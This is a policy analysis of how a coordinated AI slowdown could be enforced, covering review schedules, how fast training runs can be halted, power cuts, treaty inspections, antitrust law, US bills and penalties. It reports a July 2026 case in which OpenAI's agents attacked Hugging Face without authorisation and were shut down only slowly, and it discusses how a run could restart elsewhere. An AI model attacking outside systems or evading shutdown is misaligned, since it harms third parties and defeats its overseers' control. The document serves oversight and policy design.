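| 90 days after the run, before use in AI research | Record of monitored internal use, and compute logs | Last 14 days of the wait | The ban continues |
| Before release | Misuse safeguards and attempts by outside testers to defeat them | 30 days from application | No general release |

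If the loss matches that of the company's best existing model before day 20, the first test takes place on the day it matches. A result far above the forecast would stop training immediately.

The schedule never treats silence as approval, because an understaffed reviewer would then approve everything. But this means a reviewer can hold up a company by doing nothing. If each of the eight reviews had an independent 10 per cent chance of finishing a week late, the chance of at least one late review would be 57 per cent, and the combined lateness would average about six days. Letting training continue during the shorter reviews limits the delay when the reviewer is on time, and a late review never allows more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP of unapproved training.

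Each review period would start only once the reviewers had complete documents and working access to the model, so that a company couldn't use up the time by delivering them late. If everything ran on schedule, the only planned stop during training would be the seven days after pretraining. Leaving the chips idle for those days would cost about $97 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company could recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers, provided its compute log showed no other training on them.

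## How fast a training run can be stopped

The sample schedule stops training on day 25 if a review is late, but carrying out the stop takes time. Shutdown latency is the time from the first sign that a run should stop to confirmation that it has stopped. People have to notice the sign, confirm that it is real, decide to act and send the order. Engineers then save the model and halt the job, and somebody may have to cut the power if the company refuses. Finally, someone has to check that the run has not restarted there or elsewhere. The automated steps can take seconds or minutes, but the human steps have taken hours or days, even at a company that wanted to stop.

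### Halting the job

A training run consists of programs on many servers, which a scheduler starts together. An engineer stops the run by telling the scheduler to end those programs. The chips exchange results at every step, so none can get far if the others stop. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 Nvidia B200s, notes that one failed chip can interrupt the whole job.

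Companies often interrupt training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that staff deliberately stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months, mostly to change code or test new settings. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days. Of the 466 interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1 405B, 419 were unexpected. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes, so a company training at that scale has to be good at stopping and resuming.

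No frontier lab has published how long it takes to halt one of its largest runs on command, but the market for spare cloud machines gives some indication. Customers rent these machines at a discount, which *GoCkpt* (2025) puts at 60 to 90 per cent, because the owner can take them back at short notice. Amazon normally gives a two-minute warning. Some developers already accept that deadline when training models, and *GoCkpt* cites a cluster of 64 such machines that had 127 training failures in 24 hours.

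### Saving the model first

A company that halts a run without saving it loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes or 100 training steps as typical intervals between checkpoints. ByteDance's system can save after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. The cluster in Lablup's study had 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or about one every two and a half hours.

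*Checkmate* (2025) calculates that, with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure on Meta's 16,000-chip cluster wasted an average of 4,096 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is about $8,000. For a run on 100,000 chips, the average loss would be 25,000 chip-hours, or $50,000. A company therefore has no strong financial reason to ask for hours to wind down a run.

Saving a final checkpoint doesn't take long either. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports a save time of 8.9 seconds for a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 64 servers. The storage in Lablup's study wrote checkpoints at about 40 gigabytes a second on average. At that speed, the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take about six minutes to save.

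The final save also helps reviewers, who may need the model to find out what went wrong. But the stop order shouldn't depend on the save succeeding. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training system at WeChat that tries to save an extra checkpoint when online services need the chips back. A stop order could similarly allow ten minutes to save the model, then require a halt whether or not the save has finished.

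### Preventing a restart

Large clusters restart failed jobs automatically, so if someone stopped a run by unplugging a server, the scheduler might treat this as an ordinary fault and restart the job on a spare. In Lablup's study, the median wait before another automatic attempt was 11 minutes. Only a third of the automatic restart sequences succeeded, but the software retried repeatedly, making 73 attempts in 12 sequences. A stop order therefore also has to require removing the job from the queue and blocking access to its checkpoints.

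Starting a large job takes longer than stopping it, because the chips have to reconnect to each other and load the model. *PHOENIX* reports a restart time of 150 seconds on 64 servers. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

The run could also restart at another site. A connection of 100 gigabits a second would carry a 14-terabyte checkpoint there in about 19 minutes. The new cluster could be a different size, since systems such as WeChat's can resume a run on a different number of chips. After a run stops at one data centre, confirming that it hasn't restarted elsewhere means checking all the company's other clusters and, under an international agreement, those of its partners.

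### Cutting the power

If a company ignores an order to stop a training run, or if nobody can trust the software that would carry it out, the remaining option is to cut the power. A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, but data centres are designed to keep running when they lose grid power. Batteries supply the servers until diesel generators start.

Cutting the grid supply to a data centre may not stop a training run, because backup power is meant to keep the servers running. Someone would also have to shut down the generators or wait for them to run out of fuel, which could take days. Sites with their own power plants would be unaffected by the cut. A sudden drop in demand can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, faults on a transmission line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that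 about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared within roughly a minute and a half. Voltage and frequency rose, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts, so the Virginia event was as large as 15 such clusters disconnecting at once. A grid can cope with the loss of one cluster. If an agreement required many runs in one region to stop together, the companies would have to coordinate with the grid operator and reduce their demand in stages.

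Data centres can also reduce their power use without switching off. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the consumption of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25 per cent for three hours, mainly by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. The same kind of software could pause training first and keep customers' services running. However, the trial was small, had the owner's cooperation, and fell far short of a complete stop.

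Texas has gone further towards compulsory disconnection. Senate Bill 6, a state law from 2025, covers electricity users with a demand of at least 75 megawatts, enough to run about 75,000 H100-equivalents. Users that connect after 31 December 2025, but not older sites, generally need equipment that allows their supply to be cut when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. The law also provides for a voluntary scheme that pays large users to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. It doesn't let officials disconnect a data centre because of what it is computing, but a later law on AI could use the same equipment to do so.

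Cutting power to a whole building stops customers' work along with the training run. If a company obeys a 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute and spreads its work evenly over its sites, cutting power to one site would stop more than five times as much other work as capabilities work. Keeping training in separate halls with their own power supply would make a power cut much more usable as a threat, but the company would be less free to move chips between training and serving customers.

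### How long people took in July 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is the best-documented case of a frontier lab having to stop its own models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The time the attack ended comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. All times are in UTC.

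| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices early signs of unauthorised behaviour |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the evaluations |
| 8 to 9 July | The main attack begins |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last action against Hugging Face, after its security team cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
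| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives |
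| 29 July | OpenAI finds another checkpoint from the family in use and shuts it down |

Detecting the attack took the longest. More than ten days passed between its start and the alert, and by then Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its own systems. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The team that saw the signs in May had relevant information, but the people handling the July outage did not know it was important.

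Confirming the alert and deciding what to do took another five and a half hours. OpenAI has not published how long each step took, or how long the order took to reach the people who carried it out. The alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. The attack on Hugging Face had also spread over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

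OpenAI found the last known copy in use ten days after the first stops. On 23 July, staff had wrongly reported that the whole model family was shut down. The company had full access to its own systems, help from outside experts and strong reasons to be thorough, so outside inspectors who rely on a company's word should not expect to confirm a stop faster. A compute log listing every job that used a model or its derivatives would have made the search easier.

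OpenAI has since said that responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so a pause no longer has to wait for proof of a problem. False alarms would not cost very much. Pausing 100,000 chips for an hour costs $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so one such false alarm a week would cost about $10 million a year.

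The rule helps only if an alert arrives. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from that incident, so the result is weak evidence of how soon it would detect something unfamiliar. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down the most serious cases automatically. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that could automatically shut down a cluster above a set size, but don't say how quickly it would act.

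### Inspection deadlines in treaties

A country that suspects another of running forbidden training may have to send inspectors to confirm it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines for comparable inspections, which it calls challenge inspections.

1. The country making the accusation submits a request. The convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to block it, which takes a three-quarters majority.
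2. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.
3. It has to bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country.
4. It has to allow access inside within 108 hours of their arrival, though it can negotiate how much they see.
5. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

With the minimum notice, an inspection that used all the permitted time would end 204 hours (eight and a half days) after the notice. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these deadlines were not tested in that period.

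Nuclear inspectors can work faster. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location. If they are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can visit another building there with two hours' notice. The agency also aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.

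These deadlines are less suitable for data centres, because an owner can remove the evidence faster. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on surfaces long afterwards. The owner of a data centre can stop a training job within minutes of a warning and move its checkpoints to another site before the inspectors set out. A visit after 24 hours' notice would reveal undeclared chips, but not necessarily what they had been used for. Inspectors would also need records that the owner couldn't alter, such as the hashes from a network tap.

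*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving inspectors continuing physical access to declared sites, at least at first, and using challenge inspections to look for undeclared chips elsewhere. Inspectors would then need no notice or travel time at the declared sites, where most chips are. Only suspected hidden sites would require the slower challenge inspections.

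### What each delay allows

At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The table uses this rate to show how many FLOP the cluster would perform during each of the delays above.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Compute added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Amazon's warning to users of spare machines | 5 × 10^21 FLOP |
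| 30 minutes | OpenAI's deadline for severe alerts | 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI's alert to its first stops on 19 July | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 24 hours | Normal notice under the Additional Protocol | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8.5 days | Full course of a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | Monthly inspections | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

A violator would start just after an inspection, so a monthly cycle would allow about 10^26 FLOP of training before inspectors return, more than two and a half times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Any time spent confirming the breach and deciding what to do would allow more training.

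The time available to stop a run is the compute remaining below the limit divided by the cluster's speed. This cluster would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Inspectors would have to complete every stage in that time, which rules out any procedure that starts with a day's notice. The same cluster would take 289 days to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so monthly inspections would find the run before it had used most of its compute. A cluster ten times as large would take 29 days and could finish between two inspections.

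These figures measure only progress towards a better model, not the harm that an existing model can do while people decide whether to stop it. In July the agents went from a first foothold to control of several Hugging Face systems in less than 13 hours. A one-day delay in stopping adds little to a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it would have been too long to prevent that attack.

### Orders, expiring licences and power cuts

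An order can stop a run within minutes if the company cooperates, but if the company refuses, an order sets no limit on how long the run can continue. Expiring licences, which chips need to keep working, set a limit because the regulator can stop renewing them without any action by the company or an inspector. However, if the regulator decides to stop a run just after the chips have received new licences, the run can continue until those licences expire.

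The table compares the worst cases for the same cluster, assuming that inspectors can't shut down the backup generators and that the generators have fuel for 48 hours.

| Method | If it works well | Worst case | Compute added in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the company | Minutes | No limit | No limit |
| One-week licences | Less than a day, if they are about to expire | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
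| Four-week licences | Less than a day, if they are about to expire | 28 days | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cutting grid power | Minutes, if generators are off | 2 days, or no limit with on-site power | 7 × 10^24 FLOP with 48 hours of fuel |

Four-week licences are barely better than monthly inspections in the worst case, when every chip runs for the full four weeks. Staggering the expiry dates protects chips from a single failed renewal, and it means that the cluster would lose about 3.6 per cent of its original chips each day once renewals stopped. Since some training systems can resume on fewer chips, the company could keep training on the rest and add about half as much compute as in the worst case, or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

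The methods work better in sequence. A company might have 30 minutes to obey an order before the utility cut power to its training halls. If the company had its own generators, weekly licences would be the fallback. Each step needs someone with the authority to order it. The parties would also have to rehearse the sequence, because nobody has timed it from start to finish on a frontier training run.

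### What remains after a stop

The weights remain after a run is stopped, and even those of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. An agreement could require the same steps for any run that inspectors stopped. Otherwise, the developer could use the unfinished model internally or resume training it elsewhere.

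The company also keeps its algorithms and its staff, who know which experiments worked. If the staff continue their research during the stop, the run can start again with better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a new run after a six-month stop would need only about a third as much. A stop that long therefore has to cover experiments as well as the run.

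OpenAI's own pause was narrower. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company had moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to test its safeguards before going ahead.

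## Who runs the mechanism and how breaches are punished

A stop order works only if someone has the authority to issue it and a company would lose more by refusing than by complying. Companies could create that authority by signing an agreement among themselves. A government could give it to a regulator, or several governments could share it through an international body.

| | Agreement among companies | National regulator | International body |
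|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies that sign | Every company the country's law covers | States that join, and through them their companies |
| Powers | Publicity, agreed damages, expulsion | Fines, licences, stop orders | Inspections, with penalties that member states carry out |
| Access to evidence | Whatever the contract grants | A legal right to records and premises at home | Declared sites, plus inspections of suspected ones |
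| Time to set up | Months | One to two years after a law passes | Probably years |
| Time to act on a breach | Days, if the company cooperates | Hours with emergency powers, longer if a court steps in | Days to months |

The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it was signed. A company agreement would be much quicker, but it would leave out any lab that preferred to keep racing, and in the United States it might be illegal.

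### Why competitors can't simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, whether or not it did any good. If three labs promised each other to train fewer models, or to train them later, a court might treat the promise as such an agreement. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million and send executives to prison for up to ten years. Customers and rivals who show that the agreement harmed them can claim three times their losses.

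Safety is an unreliable defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The court refused to consider the association's argument that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In a 1969 case that more closely resembles an AI slowdown, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. Supporters of an AI slowdown would say that it protects the public, whereas the carmakers' delay harmed it, but no company can be sure a judge would accept the distinction.

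A company can legally slow down on its own, and a rival that sees this can independently do the same. Joint work on tests or security standards is also fairly safe, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. The legal risk arises when companies agree on how fast to develop or show each other their training plans. An outside auditor could reduce the risk from sharing plans by telling rivals only whether each company had kept to its limit.

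Government permission could take several forms. The Justice Department can write that it doesn't intend to sue over a proposed agreement, but its letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and companies can answer antitrust claims by showing that they followed it. The attorney general first has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption that covered limits on AI development, excluded prices and wages, and expired after a few years. Informal encouragement isn't enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. American permission also wouldn't protect the companies from European competition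 law.

OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier labs with or without government support, as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). The labs could work together on measurements and testing methods without that support, but they would probably need the government for a shared compute cap.

### What the White House accord asks for

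The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is the closest thing to an industry agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
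2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

None of the layers limits the pace of development. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures will become law.

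The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They should have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. They agreed these dates with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

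Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Opinions differ on whether it needs one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called it "a start".

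The accord is useful for a slowdown mainly because it puts an auditor in each company. Extending the auditor's work to compute use would be easier than negotiating access from scratch. But the six signatories do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which own much of the compute that labs rent. A company that abandoned the accord would also lose little except reputation.

### The bills in Congress

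A law could add penalties and cover companies that would never volunteer. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) makes this argument for independent monitors, which the senator wants every AI company to accept. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, but none had become law by that date.

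| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Form in December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Company needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
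| Limits on pace | None reported | None reported | Regulator can require them |

The original FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors and would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. That matters because California already has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and Ziosi (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) expects the way California applies it to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

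SAFE AI comes closest to a slowdown mechanism. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A compute cap would count as a bound on inputs. Since the companies would specify the bounds, their effectiveness would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject loose ones. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

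The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim such as Hugging Face could then seek compensation without showing that the developer had broken a compute limit. The draft's sponsors promise civil penalties, due process and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

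The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, or in September 2028 if Congress passed the act in March 2027. Some members of the AI Futures Project think strong limits should be in place by 2027. The sponsors released their draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

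### MIRI's draft treaty

An American law can't restrain a Chinese lab. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and no one else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that nearly every other country joins.

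The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. MIRI keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, though the council could admit other states with significant power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. It would also have to approve and monitor medium-sized training runs below the size the treaty bans. Both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence, which the agreement would support.

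The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could sanction those that stayed out. If inspections revealed a violation, the coalition could respond with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, sanctions, visa bans and, if those failed, action to disrupt the forbidden project.

These penalties would work best against smaller countries. If China or the United States accused the other of a secret training run, the accused would be one of the council's two members. It could block the finding if both members had to agree, but if either could act alone, one could punish the other on a false charge. Independent intelligence helps each side decide what to believe but doesn't settle the dispute. The most realistic penalty against either power is for the other to resume development, which would end the slowdown for everyone.

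MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, risking leaks of sensitive information, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian control. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers the race more dangerous. It concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and it proposes building up to the full agreement in stages.

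### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed on much less. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. Either government could use a hotline to ask about a suspected breach before making a public accusation. But it would learn only what the other side knew and chose to disclose. In the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure in July and OpenAI's discovery of its own part in the attack, a caller could have warned of an attack but couldn't have identified the source.

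China's formal positions support some parts of a slowdown mechanism and conflict with others. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for human control of AI and risk-based testing. It also defends every country's equal right to develop AI, opposes exclusive blocs and technological barriers, and supports an international institution within the United Nations framework. In 2025 China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Neither proposal includes a limit on training. A council of two great powers would be hard to reconcile with China's case for giving developing countries a larger voice. Amodei's plan to negotiate with China while keeping export controls would meet Beijing's existing objection to technological barriers.

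### From a suspicion to a penalty

Whoever runs the mechanism needs a procedure for handling accusations before the first one is made, because the accused will contest any rule written afterwards. The deadlines below are illustrative and apply to a company at a declared site.

1. **Challenge.** The inspectors tell the company what they suspect and order it to preserve its logs and checkpoints. It has 24 hours to explain. If the run is close to a limit, it pauses in the meantime.
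2. **Inspection.** Within three days, inspectors examine the records, interview staff and rerun a sample of the work.
3. **Finding.** A panel that took no part in the inspection has a week to decide whether there was a breach, and whether it was deliberate.
4. **Penalty.** The panel applies a published scale.
5. **Appeal.** The company has 30 days to appeal. Fines wait for the outcome, but a stop order stays in force.

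The stop order has to stay in force during the appeal because the authorities can compensate a company for idle chips if it wins, but they can't undo what it learns from a finished run. Inspectors would search a suspected hidden site without first letting the company challenge the inspection, since a day's warning is enough to move the evidence.

| Finding | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Late or inaccurate report, no advantage gained | Correction and more frequent audits |
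| Limit exceeded by mistake | The company gives up the same amount of capabilities compute later |
| Limit exceeded knowingly | It gives up twice the amount and pays a fine |
| Hidden run or falsified records | It loses the model and its training licence, and executives face prosecution |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | The penalty for the breach they suspected |

The last row is necessary because a guilty company would otherwise do better by locking the door.

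A penalty in compute takes back some of the advantage a company gained from a breach. Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents is allowed to use 15 per cent of them for capabilities work but uses 21 per cent for ten weeks. The excess is 60,000 chips for 1,680 hours, or about 100 million chip-hours. To give up twice that amount, the company could reduce its capabilities share to 5 per cent for 12 weeks.

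False alarms are a reason to escalate the response in steps. Suppose one report in 100 conceals a breach, and a test catches 90 per cent of breaches but also flags 5 per cent of honest reports. Out of 1,000 reports, it flags 9 that conceal a breach and about 50 honest ones, so only 15 per cent of the alarms are real. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags a report, the probability of a breach rises to 77 per cent, and after a third it is 98 per cent. One alarm would justify an order to preserve records, two an inspection, and three a penalty. Two tests that read the same falsified log aren't independent, so at least one should rely on other evidence, such as power readings or interviews.

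### How large a penalty has to be

By the deterrence formula from the first section, a breach doesn't pay if the probability of punishment times the loss exceeds the probability of escape times the gain. Punishment requires several things to go right. If inspectors notice 60 per cent of breaches, prove 80 per cent of those, and collect the penalty in 75 per cent of the proven cases, the probability is

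0.60 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.36.

For a breach worth $2 billion, the penalty then has to exceed

$2 billion × 0.64 / 0.36 ≈ $3.6 billion.

If better inspections raise the first figure from 60 to 90 per cent, the probability of punishment becomes 54 per cent, and a penalty of $1.7 billion is enough.

Existing fines are far smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving the 290,000-chip cluster in the sample schedule idle would cost that much in an hour and 43 minutes. The EU AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The maximum fine would reach $3.6 billion only for a company with turnover of about $120 billion or more. Both laws mainly cover transparency and risk management, so their fines were not designed to enforce a slowdown.

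Larger fines stop helping when the prize is a decisive lead, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation Basu reports Anthropic was aiming for, could gain $10 trillion by cheating. Even if the penalty were the entire company, the probability of punishment would have to exceed 10/12, or 83 per cent, to deter it. Each of the same three stages would then have to succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

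It may also be impossible to punish a violator that has already gained a decisive advantage. A state with such a military advantage could ignore sanctions, and a company that its government now depended on could expect a pardon. A breach that inspectors discover too late therefore counts as one they missed. If they detect 90 per cent of breaches but half of those detections come too late, the useful detection rate is 45 per cent. Stopping such breaches earlier is more effective than increasing the fines for them.

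Executives and staff have their own incentives. A chief executive who expects to leave next year may not care about a fine the company will pay in three years, but the threat of personal prosecution can still be a deterrent. Heavy penalties also discourage people from admitting mistakes. US antitrust officials deal with this by not prosecuting the first cartel member that confesses, and a slowdown regulator could reduce the penalty for a company that reported its own breach before an inspection.

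### Protecting people who report a breach

Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection most where technical checks are weak, for example in establishing an experiment's real purpose. SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks. Financial rewards may also matter, because an engineer who speaks up could lose valuable shares and a career in a small industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same share of a $3.6 billion penalty would be $360 million to about $1.1 billion. Rewards that large would attract false reports, so informants should have to supply something inspectors can check, such as a job number or the location of a checkpoint.

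No domestic law protects someone who exposes a secret project run by their own government. An international body could interview staff without a manager or official present, and member states could offer to resettle informants and their families. Neither measure would help people whose government learned of the report before they could leave.

### The case for starting inspections now

Some supporters of a slowdown think it lacks political will, not technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes,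 so the inspectors would mainly need permission to see those records. AI agents could search them for signs of a breach.

Daily questioning by inspectors partly answers the objection that owners can falsify technical evidence, because a company would have to keep its logs, messages, code and employees' stories consistent, which is much harder than faking one data feed. But the inspectors would see only the labs they knew about. According to AI Frontiers, chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity data should reveal any others. Koopmanschap and Barten were less confident about finding large sites that had been deliberately hidden.

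The proposal also gives up most secrecy. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because employees move between labs, publish research and share discoveries internally, and because states can already steal the rest through spies and cyberattacks. It cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. However, unlike counting warheads, which doesn't reveal how to build them, reading a lab's code reveals how to train its models. Theft is also slow and often yields only fragments, whereas inspectors with complete access could remove most of the leading country's advantage in algorithms. That might make the leading country refuse the agreement, or make it more attractive to the country behind.

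Companies could limit leaks by letting inspectors read code only on machines at the company's site and by barring them from working for a rival for some years. Neither rule would restrain an inspector who reports to an intelligence service. Technical systems that reveal only whether a company complied would protect secrets better, so the parties could start with human inspectors and switch to these systems as they become reliable.

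Finding enough inspectors would take time. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five employees, so having two inspectors on duty at each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September database would require 860 people. That is more than the Bureau of Industry and Security's funded workforce in 2024, and the number would double if each country sent its own pair. The inspectors would also need skills that AI companies pay very well for. AI tools could reduce the amount of reading inspectors have to do, but the sites would still need as many people to watch the doors.

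### Objections to slowing down at all

Better inspections wouldn't satisfy people who object to the goal. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI promises large benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman also distinguishes pacing from stopping and expects rapid progress to continue. Zuckerberg opposes even a coordinated slowdown. MIRI answers that nobody knows how to align superintelligent AI, so building it first would not make a country safe. Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which inspections can't settle. They could help more with the dispute over China, because inspections that worked would weaken the argument that a pause only helps the side that cheats.

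Critics also fear that the leading companies would write the rules to protect themselves. A slowdown tends to preserve companies' ranking on the day it starts. Audits also have fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small lab's budget. A $5 million audit is 5 per cent of the budget of a lab that spends $100 million a year, but 0.05 per cent for one that spends $10 billion. The first FRONTIER Act addressed this by giving smaller developers lighter duties. If the exemption is too generous, however, a large company could fund capabilities research at small ones.

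Suspicion grew in October, when *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it harder than it is today to block a dangerous model. Hashim thinks the company's business interests won, and that a weak law could keep a stronger one from passing. An antitrust exemption would carry a similar risk, because executives who meet to discuss compute limits could also discuss prices. A government official should attend these meetings and keep a record.

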